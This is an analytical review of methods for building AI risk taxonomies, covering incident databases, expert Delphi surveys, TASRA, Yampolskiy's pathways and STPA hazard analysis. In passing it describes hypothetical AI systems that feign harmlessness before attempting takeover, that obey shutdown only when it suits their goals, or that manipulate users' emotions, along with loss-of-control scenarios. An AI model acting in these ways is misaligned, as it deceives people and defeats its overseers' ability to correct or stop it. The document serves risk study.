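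Incident databases cannot record incidents of a harm that has never happened. They partly compensate by also recording hazards, near misses and the results of safety tests. For example, the AIID has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and three of its 12 entries on self-harm in 2025 were reports of tests in which researchers had obtained dangerous replies. But someone still has to observe a dangerous system or a near miss, which is impossible when the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. In that case, readers cannot infer from an empty category how likely the harm is.

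### What incidents add

Reporting bias weakens claims about how common a harm is much more than claims that it happens at all. One well-documented case is enough to show that a risk is real, even if the database missed many others. Repeated mentions of the risk in frameworks cannot show this. Incident reports can also describe how the harm came about, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires knowing how it happens in practice.

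Recorded incidents can also reveal categories that a taxonomy built from documents lacks. Saeri and colleagues had built their taxonomy of measures for reducing risks entirely from published documents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared it with what people had done after AI failures. They collected 9,705 news articles about incidents, found responses in 6,893 of them, and assigned 23,994 labels to those responses. About 40% of the labels had no place in the original taxonomy, so the researchers added four categories: restricting or correcting a system, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. Companies evidently do respond with denial, which frameworks that recommend good practice have no reason to list.

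*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers warn about, those that researchers write about and those that appear in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The developers' warnings came from model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest. Many developers had copied their text from other cards, and removing the repetition left 2,863 distinct risks.

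GPT-4o then sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents into the seven domains of the MIT repository. For the researchers' risks, Rao and colleagues used an early version of the repository with its existing labels. The table gives the results for five of the domains.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
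| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the two remaining domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they described and 27% of incidents, while AI system safety made up 37% of the risks and 24% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook this kind of harm.

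The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers. A deepfake scam has a victim, a date and an obvious connection to AI, so it passes the six filters easily, and the databases may well exaggerate the share of such scams. But even if their true share were only a third of the recorded one, it would still exceed the share that developers gave to malicious use of every kind. The gap between researchers and incidents is only five percentage points, and labelling errors could explain part of it. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it labelled 32 of them as malicious use that human coders had put elsewhere. If it made the same mistake with incidents, it would have inflated the share attributed to malicious use.

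Developers may overlook fraud because it doesn't require the model to malfunction. A video generator that produces a convincing face is working as intended, even when a scammer is using it. One model card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk but didn't include what people might do with them. Paeth and colleagues had the same difficulty with the taxonomy of technical causes, which fit deepfakes poorly because nothing in the system had failed.

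Correcting the researchers' list simply to match the incidents would be a mistake, because incident databases are worst at recording socioeconomic and environmental harms, which make up 18% of researchers' risks and 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues accordingly describe the researchers' interest in these harms as forward-looking. The comparison is most informative where incidents are more common than the literature suggests, since a harm's absence from the databases is weak evidence that it isn't occurring.

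### Filling the gaps with generated scenarios

If incident records leave out slow and future harms, a language model might be able to suggest them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* tried this with GPT-4o mini for AI agents in the workplace. It started from Li and colleagues' incident-based taxonomy and from descriptions of 2,078 tasks in a US government database of occupations. For each task, the model had to suggest up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm, considering the agent itself, the people working with it, and the wider effects on organisations and society.

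This produced 8,356 scenarios. The researchers added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from an experiment in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. They then extended Li and colleagues' taxonomy by adding categories for the cases that didn't fit, much as the MIT team had done with its starting framework. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

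The scenarios added a kind of harm that incident databases miss. In the second-largest category, which makes up 21.3% of the scenarios, workers' abilities erode, mostly because people lose the habit of checking and questioning what the agent produces. In 97% of these scenarios, the agent assists a worker rather than replacing one. Most are of limited severity, and nothing that happens on a single day would be reported in the news.

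GPT-4o mini may not have discovered this risk independently, since it was presumably trained on many texts about it. Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation deprives people of the practice they need when a system fails. When a second language model rated all the scenarios, it gave them an average of 1.80 out of 5 for originality and 1.28 for rarity. Workers who rated a sample from their own occupations gave about 3 for both, perhaps because they had read less about AI risks. The scenarios seem to apply familiar ideas to particular jobs. That is useful to an employer who wants to know what could go wrong in an accounts department, but it does not make the ideas independent of the literature.

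The method has its own gaps. None of the 8,356 scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that came entirely from the much smaller set of incidents. The model processed one task at a time, so conflicts between states were unlikely to come up. Probably for the same reason, only 1% of the scenarios concerned people losing their jobs, although half of those were rated critical. Different tasks or a different prompt could have changed these shares, and *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* warns that they are not estimates of how often the risks occur in real workplaces.

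Generated scenarios can therefore put slow harms back on a list, but unlike recorded incidents, they are not evidence that those harms have happened. The 45 workers in the study rated the scenarios' plausibility at an average of 4.03 out of 5. Testing whether agents erode people's skills would require measuring those skills before and after the agents are introduced.

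## Using expert judgement to build and rank categories

Researchers can ask experts which categories a taxonomy should have, or they can supply the categories and ask how serious each risk is. Both methods give a list of risks the authority of experts, but experts who only rate a list cannot add a risk that the researchers left out. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) had their panel name the risks and then rank them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories came from published literature.

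Both teams used the Delphi method, which *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* traces to the US military in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a forceful or senior person to sway the others than it would be in a meeting, and the later rounds still let the experts learn from one another.

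### When experts supply the categories

Mahl and colleagues studied how health authorities might use AI to communicate with the public in emergencies such as epidemics. In the first round, 54 experts from 27 countries answered open questions about AI's benefits, risks and likely future. The researchers merged similar answers about risks and challenges into a list of 20, which they sorted into six groups, such as "privacy and transparency concerns". In the second round, 34 of the experts ranked the three risks they considered most important. Each first choice received three points, each second choice two and each third choice one.

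Algorithmic bias ranked first and data privacy second, although 11 experts had picked each. Deepening disparities ranked above overreliance on AI even though only six experts picked it, compared with eight for overreliance, presumably because those six placed it higher.

In response to the open question, the experts named risks that a general taxonomy would probably not list separately, such as oversimplified messages and dependence on a particular provider. However, a panel can only suggest risks that its members think of. About three-quarters of these experts specialised in risk communication, and 46% rated their own knowledge of AI as basic, so they were better placed to say what could go wrong in a health campaign than to foresee new ways for AI systems to fail. Even in this study, the experts built only part of the taxonomy, because the researchers decided where one category ended and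 the next began.

Other studies give experts a draft to revise. For *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, a researcher wrote the first version of a checklist and a panel refined it. For *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, experts voted on 29 candidate items and could suggest more. Revising a draft takes less work than starting from nothing, and the panel can still fill gaps.

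Saeri and colleagues kept their 24 categories fixed, but some experts used the comment boxes to dispute them. One argued that a lack of transparency causes harm only through other risks on the list. Another described multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, as more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. These objections could affect the scores but not the categories, which a panel drawing up the list might have merged or deleted.

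### Rating 24 fixed categories

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through invitations, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They invited 826 people directly or after a nomination by another participant, and 163 of those completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The final panel had 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

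Each expert chose the risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The scale, adapted partly from CSET's harm framework, described each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of the ten kinds.

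| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
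| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's description of the scale.

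The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues left the second scenario vague because they worried that a figure such as a share of GDP would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. The experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

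The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings and anonymous comments, some with an AI-generated summary. One expert changed their scores for competitive dynamics (the pressure on companies and countries to develop AI quickly) after reading arguments that competition could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Others read the comments and kept their original ratings. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

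The method doesn't require the panel to agree at the end, and Saeri and colleagues did not set a threshold for consensus on severity. They averaged the experts' probabilities for each level and reported a mean severity between 1 and 5. If pₖ is the probability that an expert gives to level k, that expert's expected severity is

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Experts can disagree widely and still arrive at the same expected severity. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% to the five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and another assigns 0%, 5%, 45%, 50% and 0%. Both estimates have an expected severity of 3.45, but the first expert sees a one-in-five chance of catastrophe and the second sees none. The panel disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so those probabilities need separate attention.

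### What the experts concluded

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These are the five with the highest mean severity, with intervals for business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
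| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the panel's answers and measuring how much the average varies. The intervals show how much the result might have differed with another group of similar experts, but not how far such experts are from the truth. Even without counting that error, the intervals are wide enough that the order of the five risks means little.

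With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half. One expert thought fairly simple cooperation could help a lot, and suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. But Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high initial ratings had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce.

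A loss of $100 billion also counts as "catastrophic" even if nobody dies, so the main result does not mean that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of killing a million people.

The experts did not estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the probabilities for each category can't be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if the categories mostly describe different routes to the same few disasters, the overall chance could be close to the highest figure for any one category, 21.5%.

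### How the questionnaire affected the answers

The ten kinds of harm on the scale did not include harm to AI systems, yet one of the 24 risks was "AI welfare and rights". The 48 experts on this subject were told to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and their comments suggest they were rating different things. One thought there was almost certainly no risk, but added that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that caused by all factory farming. Another was more concerned about people making harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare.

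Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant. However, they still included it in their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The rating scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so the low ratings also cannot show whether the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed rarely mention AI welfare out of neglect or scepticism.

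The scale also had no column for psychological harm, which MIT's incident tracker later listed as a separate kind of harm. A chatbot user who gradually stopped seeing her friends would hardly count on this scale unless her isolation led to something else, such as an injury or a financial loss. The omission may have affected the rating of "overreliance and unsafe use", the category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns that the scale didn't capture, or that risks outside their own fields seemed more striking to them.

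Two of the highest-rated categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system acting against human goals. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both. One expert justified a high rating for dangerous capabilities by citing deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, which would fit at least as well under weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but they write in their supplementary material that they chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive. Merging the two categories would have made room for another risk in the top five, even if the experts' views had stayed the same.

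The financial thresholds caused difficulties too. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. Commenters on fraud, cyberattacks and false information treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because losses would reach $100 billion in five years. By that reasoning, ordinary fraud was already on course to count as catastrophic. An expert who had a single disaster in mind would have given a catastrophic outcome a much lower probability.

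It was also unclear what the experts should compare the harm with. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was better off. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they hardly changed, the experts might have been estimating dangers that would exist without AI.

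Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The interval for false information extends below the line, even though that risk is in the top five. The exact count of 18 is therefore much less certain than the general finding that these experts consider catastrophic outcomes plausible for most of the listed risks.

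### Severity and frequency in the literature

Experts gave competitive dynamics the joint-highest mean severity rating, but it makes up only about 1% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted from published frameworks. The most common subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, was not in the experts' top five. This mismatch does not by itself show that writers have focused on the wrong risks.

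Competition looks less neglected in a count of documents than in a count of risks, and the result also depends on which texts researchers count. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found competitive dynamics in 251 documents, making it one of only four subdomains mentioned in more than 30% of all the documents studied. Only 41 of the 251 covered it well. These figures could be used to describe competition as neglected, common, or common but rarely covered well.

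The experts' rating has a different problem. Competition is more a cause of harm than a harm in itself. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". To rate the severity of a cause, an expert has to decide how much of the resulting damage to include, so two experts who agree on all the facts could still give it very different ratings. One expert included a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, on the grounds that competition encourages companies to build chatbots that keep people talking. The expert who objected to the transparency category left out its consequences because other categories already covered them, and gave that category a low chance of harm.

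A high score for competition is a good reason to find out how it leads to harm and what might prevent that. The score doesn't show that competition is more dangerous than false information, since competition may cause some of the false information.

### Who counts as an expert

Nearly everyone on the panel met the requirement of two years' relevant experience, but that experience doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters often lack. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues, and those who study a particular risk may be especially worried about it.

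A different group of people rated each risk. Environmental harm had 34 raters and dangerous capabilities had 120, though some people may have rated both. A difference between two scores could therefore reflect a difference between the risks or between the people who study them. Only the question about top concerns went to the whole panel, and it did not cover probability.

Some perspectives were scarce on the panel. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Nine worked for companies developing the most advanced AI. The criteria also favoured people who study or manage AI risks over people who experience the harm, such as workers who have lost jobs to automation. The panel was not independent of the literature either. Many members co-authored the study, and its co-authors include Golpayegani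 and Mylius, who have built classifications of AI risks or incidents themselves. Agreement between the panel and published frameworks may therefore be partly due to the same people contributing to both.

Defenders of such surveys usually argue that nothing better exists for harms that have not happened, because incident records and counts of published mentions cannot show how likely those harms are. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that the Delphi method is well suited to subjects where data are limited and conditions change quickly.

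This is a fair argument for asking experts, but it doesn't make their numbers accurate. Experts disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralization, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses give some guidance. Their judgement is therefore least reliable where there is the least other evidence to use. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard a 10% estimate agrees with a forecast of just over 1%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although at least one of them counted only events that kill hundreds of millions of people as "catastrophic".

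The experts' reasons can be easier to test than their probabilities. One expert who gave misalignment a high rating expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system carry out sustained cyberattacks. Researchers can measure how long a task AI systems can complete long before 2030. A 10% estimate for a single catastrophe is harder to test because it is compatible with either outcome.

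## Building a taxonomy from first principles

A designer can also build a taxonomy by logic, without first collecting examples. Every harm is either intended or unintended, so a taxonomy with those two categories covers every harm, including ones that have never happened. The designer can then divide each category with a further question. If every question has a definite answer and the permitted answers cover every case, the finished taxonomy will still cover every harm.

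Engineers apply the same logic in fault tree analysis, where they start with an event they want to prevent and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Critch and Russell (2023) used this method in *TASRA* to build an exhaustive taxonomy of the harms AI could cause to whole societies. They also warn that an exhaustive taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every harm but do neither.

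### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015; final version 2016) combines the two stages at which an AI system can become dangerous with four kinds of cause. This gives eight pathways, and the paper includes examples of each.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | A programmer sabotages the system | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer |
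| Mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract an AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly |
| The system itself | The system develops its own goals while improving itself | The system pretends to be harmless for years, then tries to take over |

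Filling in a grid like this leads the designer to consider combinations that nobody has seen. Someone working from incident reports would have no reason to list an AI that arrives from outer space, and Yampolskiy presumably thought of it because the grid had a cell to fill. But a far-fetched danger takes up as much of the grid as a likely one. Yampolskiy thought the flipped bit was highly unlikely and that deliberate malevolent design was the most important problem.

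The pathways also overlap. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most of the problems could fit several pathways, that a system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment, and that these two stages are hard to tell apart when a system keeps improving itself. The scheme therefore doesn't meet Nickerson and colleagues' requirement that every object have exactly one characteristic in each dimension.

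Critch and Russell argue that Yampolskiy's taxonomy isn't exhaustive either, because it presumes that a system's creators share a single intention. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The algorithms had no common creator whose purpose or mistake could explain the crash. Yampolskiy did mention that a group of AI systems can be dangerous even if each one is safe, but he put this under systems that become dangerous by themselves. He had defined that category by self-modification, and trading algorithms can cause a crash without modifying themselves.

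### TASRA's five questions

Critch and Russell's taxonomy classifies harms by who created the technology and what they expected or intended. The user answers up to five questions in order. For each of the first four, a "no" determines the type of harm and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
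| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they primarily acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponization |

Critch and Russell illustrate several of these types with fictional stories. In "bigger than expected", a social media company generates hate speech to train its filters, and it leaks onto the internet. In "worse than expected", an email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending others, and a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. In "wilful indifference", a company learns from automated testing that it can gain users by creating problems that only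 its own products solve. Some employees object, but the company carries on because the strategy is profitable.

The taxonomy's main example of diffused responsibility is the "production web", a scenario in which competing companies automate their management and then almost all other work, because companies that keep human staff can't match the prices of automated ones. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing form a loop that needs no human workers or customers. The companies no longer have a commercial reason to protect people, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that this is a disaster, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily.

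Nothing like this has happened, so it could not appear in an incident database. A tree built by logic still has a place for it, which is the method's main advantage over working from cases. But its place in the tree is not evidence that the disaster is likely. Readers have to judge the story by Critch and Russell's arguments about competition and their comparisons with industries that have proved hard to regulate.

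The tree's questions are harder to answer than they look. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and many of its users withdraw from their friends. If the company thought the chatbot would relieve loneliness, the harm was worse than expected. If its own researchers had warned about dependence and it released the chatbot anyway, the harm came from wilful indifference. Users have the same experience in both cases, so coders need evidence of what the company expected. That evidence is inside the company, which has an incentive to prefer the more innocent explanation, and its staff may have disagreed about what to expect. The tree also has no thresholds for a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk. Although every case has a category in principle, two coders who disagree may never find out which one is right.

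A complete tree can also leave out distinctions that matter. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* has no variable for whether people are involved in causing a catastrophe, or how many. A lone extremist and a large criminal organisation would both count as criminal weaponization, although stopping them might require different measures. Another question would separate them, but designers cannot add questions indefinitely. Five independent yes-or-no questions already allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and *TASRA* has only six types because most answers end the questioning early.

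### A category with no test

A complete taxonomy may offer little to someone planning a test, as voice-cloning fraud shows. Suppose a company sells software that can copy a voice from a short recording, and a fraudster uses it to imitate an elderly man's daughter on the phone and persuade him to send money. If such calls became widespread, the harm would be large enough for *TASRA* to cover, and it would fit one of the taxonomy's categories.

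It is less clear which of Critch and Russell's categories covers the voice-cloning fraud. Their questions concern the creators, so the fraud was "worse than expected" if the company hadn't foreseen it and "wilful indifference" if it had. But their examples of criminal weaponization include ordinary tools that criminals repurpose, such as a delivery drone carrying explosives, and voice-cloning fraud looks much the same. The fraud is easier to place in Yampolskiy's scheme. Slattery and colleagues, who adapted that scheme for their causal taxonomy, put fake news written with a language model for political gain under deliberate action after deployment, and the fraud would go there too.

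Even with the category settled, a tester would still have to decide what to measure. The tester could measure how long a recording the software needs, how often relatives mistake the copy for the real person, whether the software checks that the speaker has consented, or how many calls one fraudster can make in a day. Criminal weaponization covers all of these, but it also covers exploding drones, for which none of these measurements would make sense. *TASRA* is more helpful on who should act. Critch and Russell recommend outside audits and industry standards for wilful indifference. For criminal weaponization, they suggest a built-in filter that blocks unacceptable requests and that users cannot easily remove.

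Yampolskiy's and *TASRA*'s categories can cover so much because they are very broad. A test needs a much narrower category, such as "the software clones a voice without the speaker's consent". Designers cannot prove that a list of such narrow categories is complete. They can at best estimate statistically how much is missing.

### Starting from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, produces categories that are closer to tests. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems, many of which happen because people and machines interact badly even though no part has broken. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes how to apply it to advanced AI in four steps:

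1. The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system.
2. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they can give and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, or "control action", the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. It may be missing when the system needs it, it may cause harm when given, it may come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may last too long or stop too soon.
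4. The analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about.

In the voice-cloning case, the loss is the victims' savings, and one control action is suspending a customer's account. The company might fail to suspend the fraudster, or it might suspend a patient who relies on the software because she lost her voice to illness. It might suspend the fraudster only after the calls have gone out, or lift the suspension too soon. The analyst then asks why a suspension would come late. Perhaps victims complain to their banks and the banks never tell the company. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, but the company could check for it by having a bank file a trial complaint and timing the response.

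Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The safety frameworks of leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, although the estimate was made in hindsight and the trial didn't concern advanced AI.

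Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use an AI agent to write code. The documents assigned nobody to several duties, including assessing catastrophic risks and pausing the agent's work. They gave someone the authority to expand a deployment but gave nobody the authority to reduce it. The researchers also found that a correct order to stop the agent could come too late if monitoring or approval was slow. They found that safeguards could weaken gradually without any of them failing, as exceptions pile up and the same number of reviewers has to check more and more AI-written code.

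Most of these problems would fit under governance failure in the MIT AI Risk Repository, but someone who read only that label would not know to ask who can reduce a deployment. Testing the model would not lead them to ask either. Carlucci and colleagues identified possible weaknesses, but had no operational data to show whether they occur in practice. A company may also have assigned the missing duties without saying so publicly.

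Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control maps and find different hazards. The first step, defining the losses, especially affects the results because an analyst who leaves out a loss has no reason to look for its causes. Their own analysis defined losses from the company's point of view and concentrated on stolen intellectual property and loss of control over the company's code and infrastructure, so it would be unlikely to identify loneliness among chatbot users.

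The choice of system to model has a similar effect. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, catalogued ways people could lose control of AI. In one, a system obeys an order to shut down only when obeying doesn't interfere with its own goals. Their model has human controllers in charge of a process that contains an AI. They say it doesn't yet cover multiple AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller. It would therefore miss the production web. They add that, to their knowledge, no method of hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

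Analysts increasingly use AI for this work, which creates another way to miss hazards. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, had language models suggest scenarios and then reviewed the output themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools and identified hazards such as unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Such flaws could remove a hazard from the list without anyone noticing.

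### Tracing paths from hazard to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment adds estimates of how likely each harm is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its methods to a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors, the first to combine fault trees with event trees on a large scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an event tree as running forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes. There had been too few reactor accidents to count, but engineers could estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and combine those estimates to work out how likely an accident was.

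Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, built a taxonomy for this kind of work by considering what an AI system needs in order to perceive the world and act on it. It has four top-level categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning the access, tools and surroundings that allow the system to act
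- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that suffer the harm

Four more levels lead down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim to be comprehensive only at the upper levels and expect assessors to add their own hazards at the lowest. They also allow categories to overlap, because real risks cross boundaries and a strict division could hide how they interact.

An assessor takes one item at a time, such as a capability, and considers what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. The assessor then looks at combinations. A system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could plan sophisticated attacks that would be impossible if any of the three were missing. A list with a separate entry for each could easily omit this risk.

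Assessors must also consider how a system could cause harm both when it works and when it fails. This makes them less likely to overlook malicious uses such as deepfake scams, which Rao and colleagues found developers' warnings rarely mention. Finally, assessors trace how a harm spreads. If many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic systems with the same bias, one group of patients could receive worse care wherever they go, though each error might look minor to someone testing a single system.

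To estimate how likely a harm is, the assessor divides the path to it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the three probabilities were 50%, 20% and 1%, the result would be 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Nobody knows enough to justify exact figures, so assessors choose from nine bands of likelihood, the lowest of which covers probabilities below one in a trillion. They also choose from six levels of severity.

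Multiplying the estimates is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose a voice-cloning company has two filters, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If the filters fail independently, 1% of fraudulent requests will get past both, but if they rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, 10% will. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, usually without justification. Checking each pair of quantities for dependence quickly becomes laborious, since n quantities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten quantities.

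Dividing a risk into steps can also show what to test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attacks in a year, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. The same factors apply to voice-cloning fraud. If 100 fraudsters each made 500 calls a year, 2% of the calls succeeded and each success cost the victim $5,000, the annual loss would be $5 million. Software that let them make ten times as many calls would raise the loss to $50 million, even if the voices were no more convincing. A developer who tested only how realistic the voices sounded would miss this increase. The paper reports that AI added to the risk of some cyberattacks by making attackers more capable, and to the risk of others by increasing the number of attacks or making them easier for beginners.

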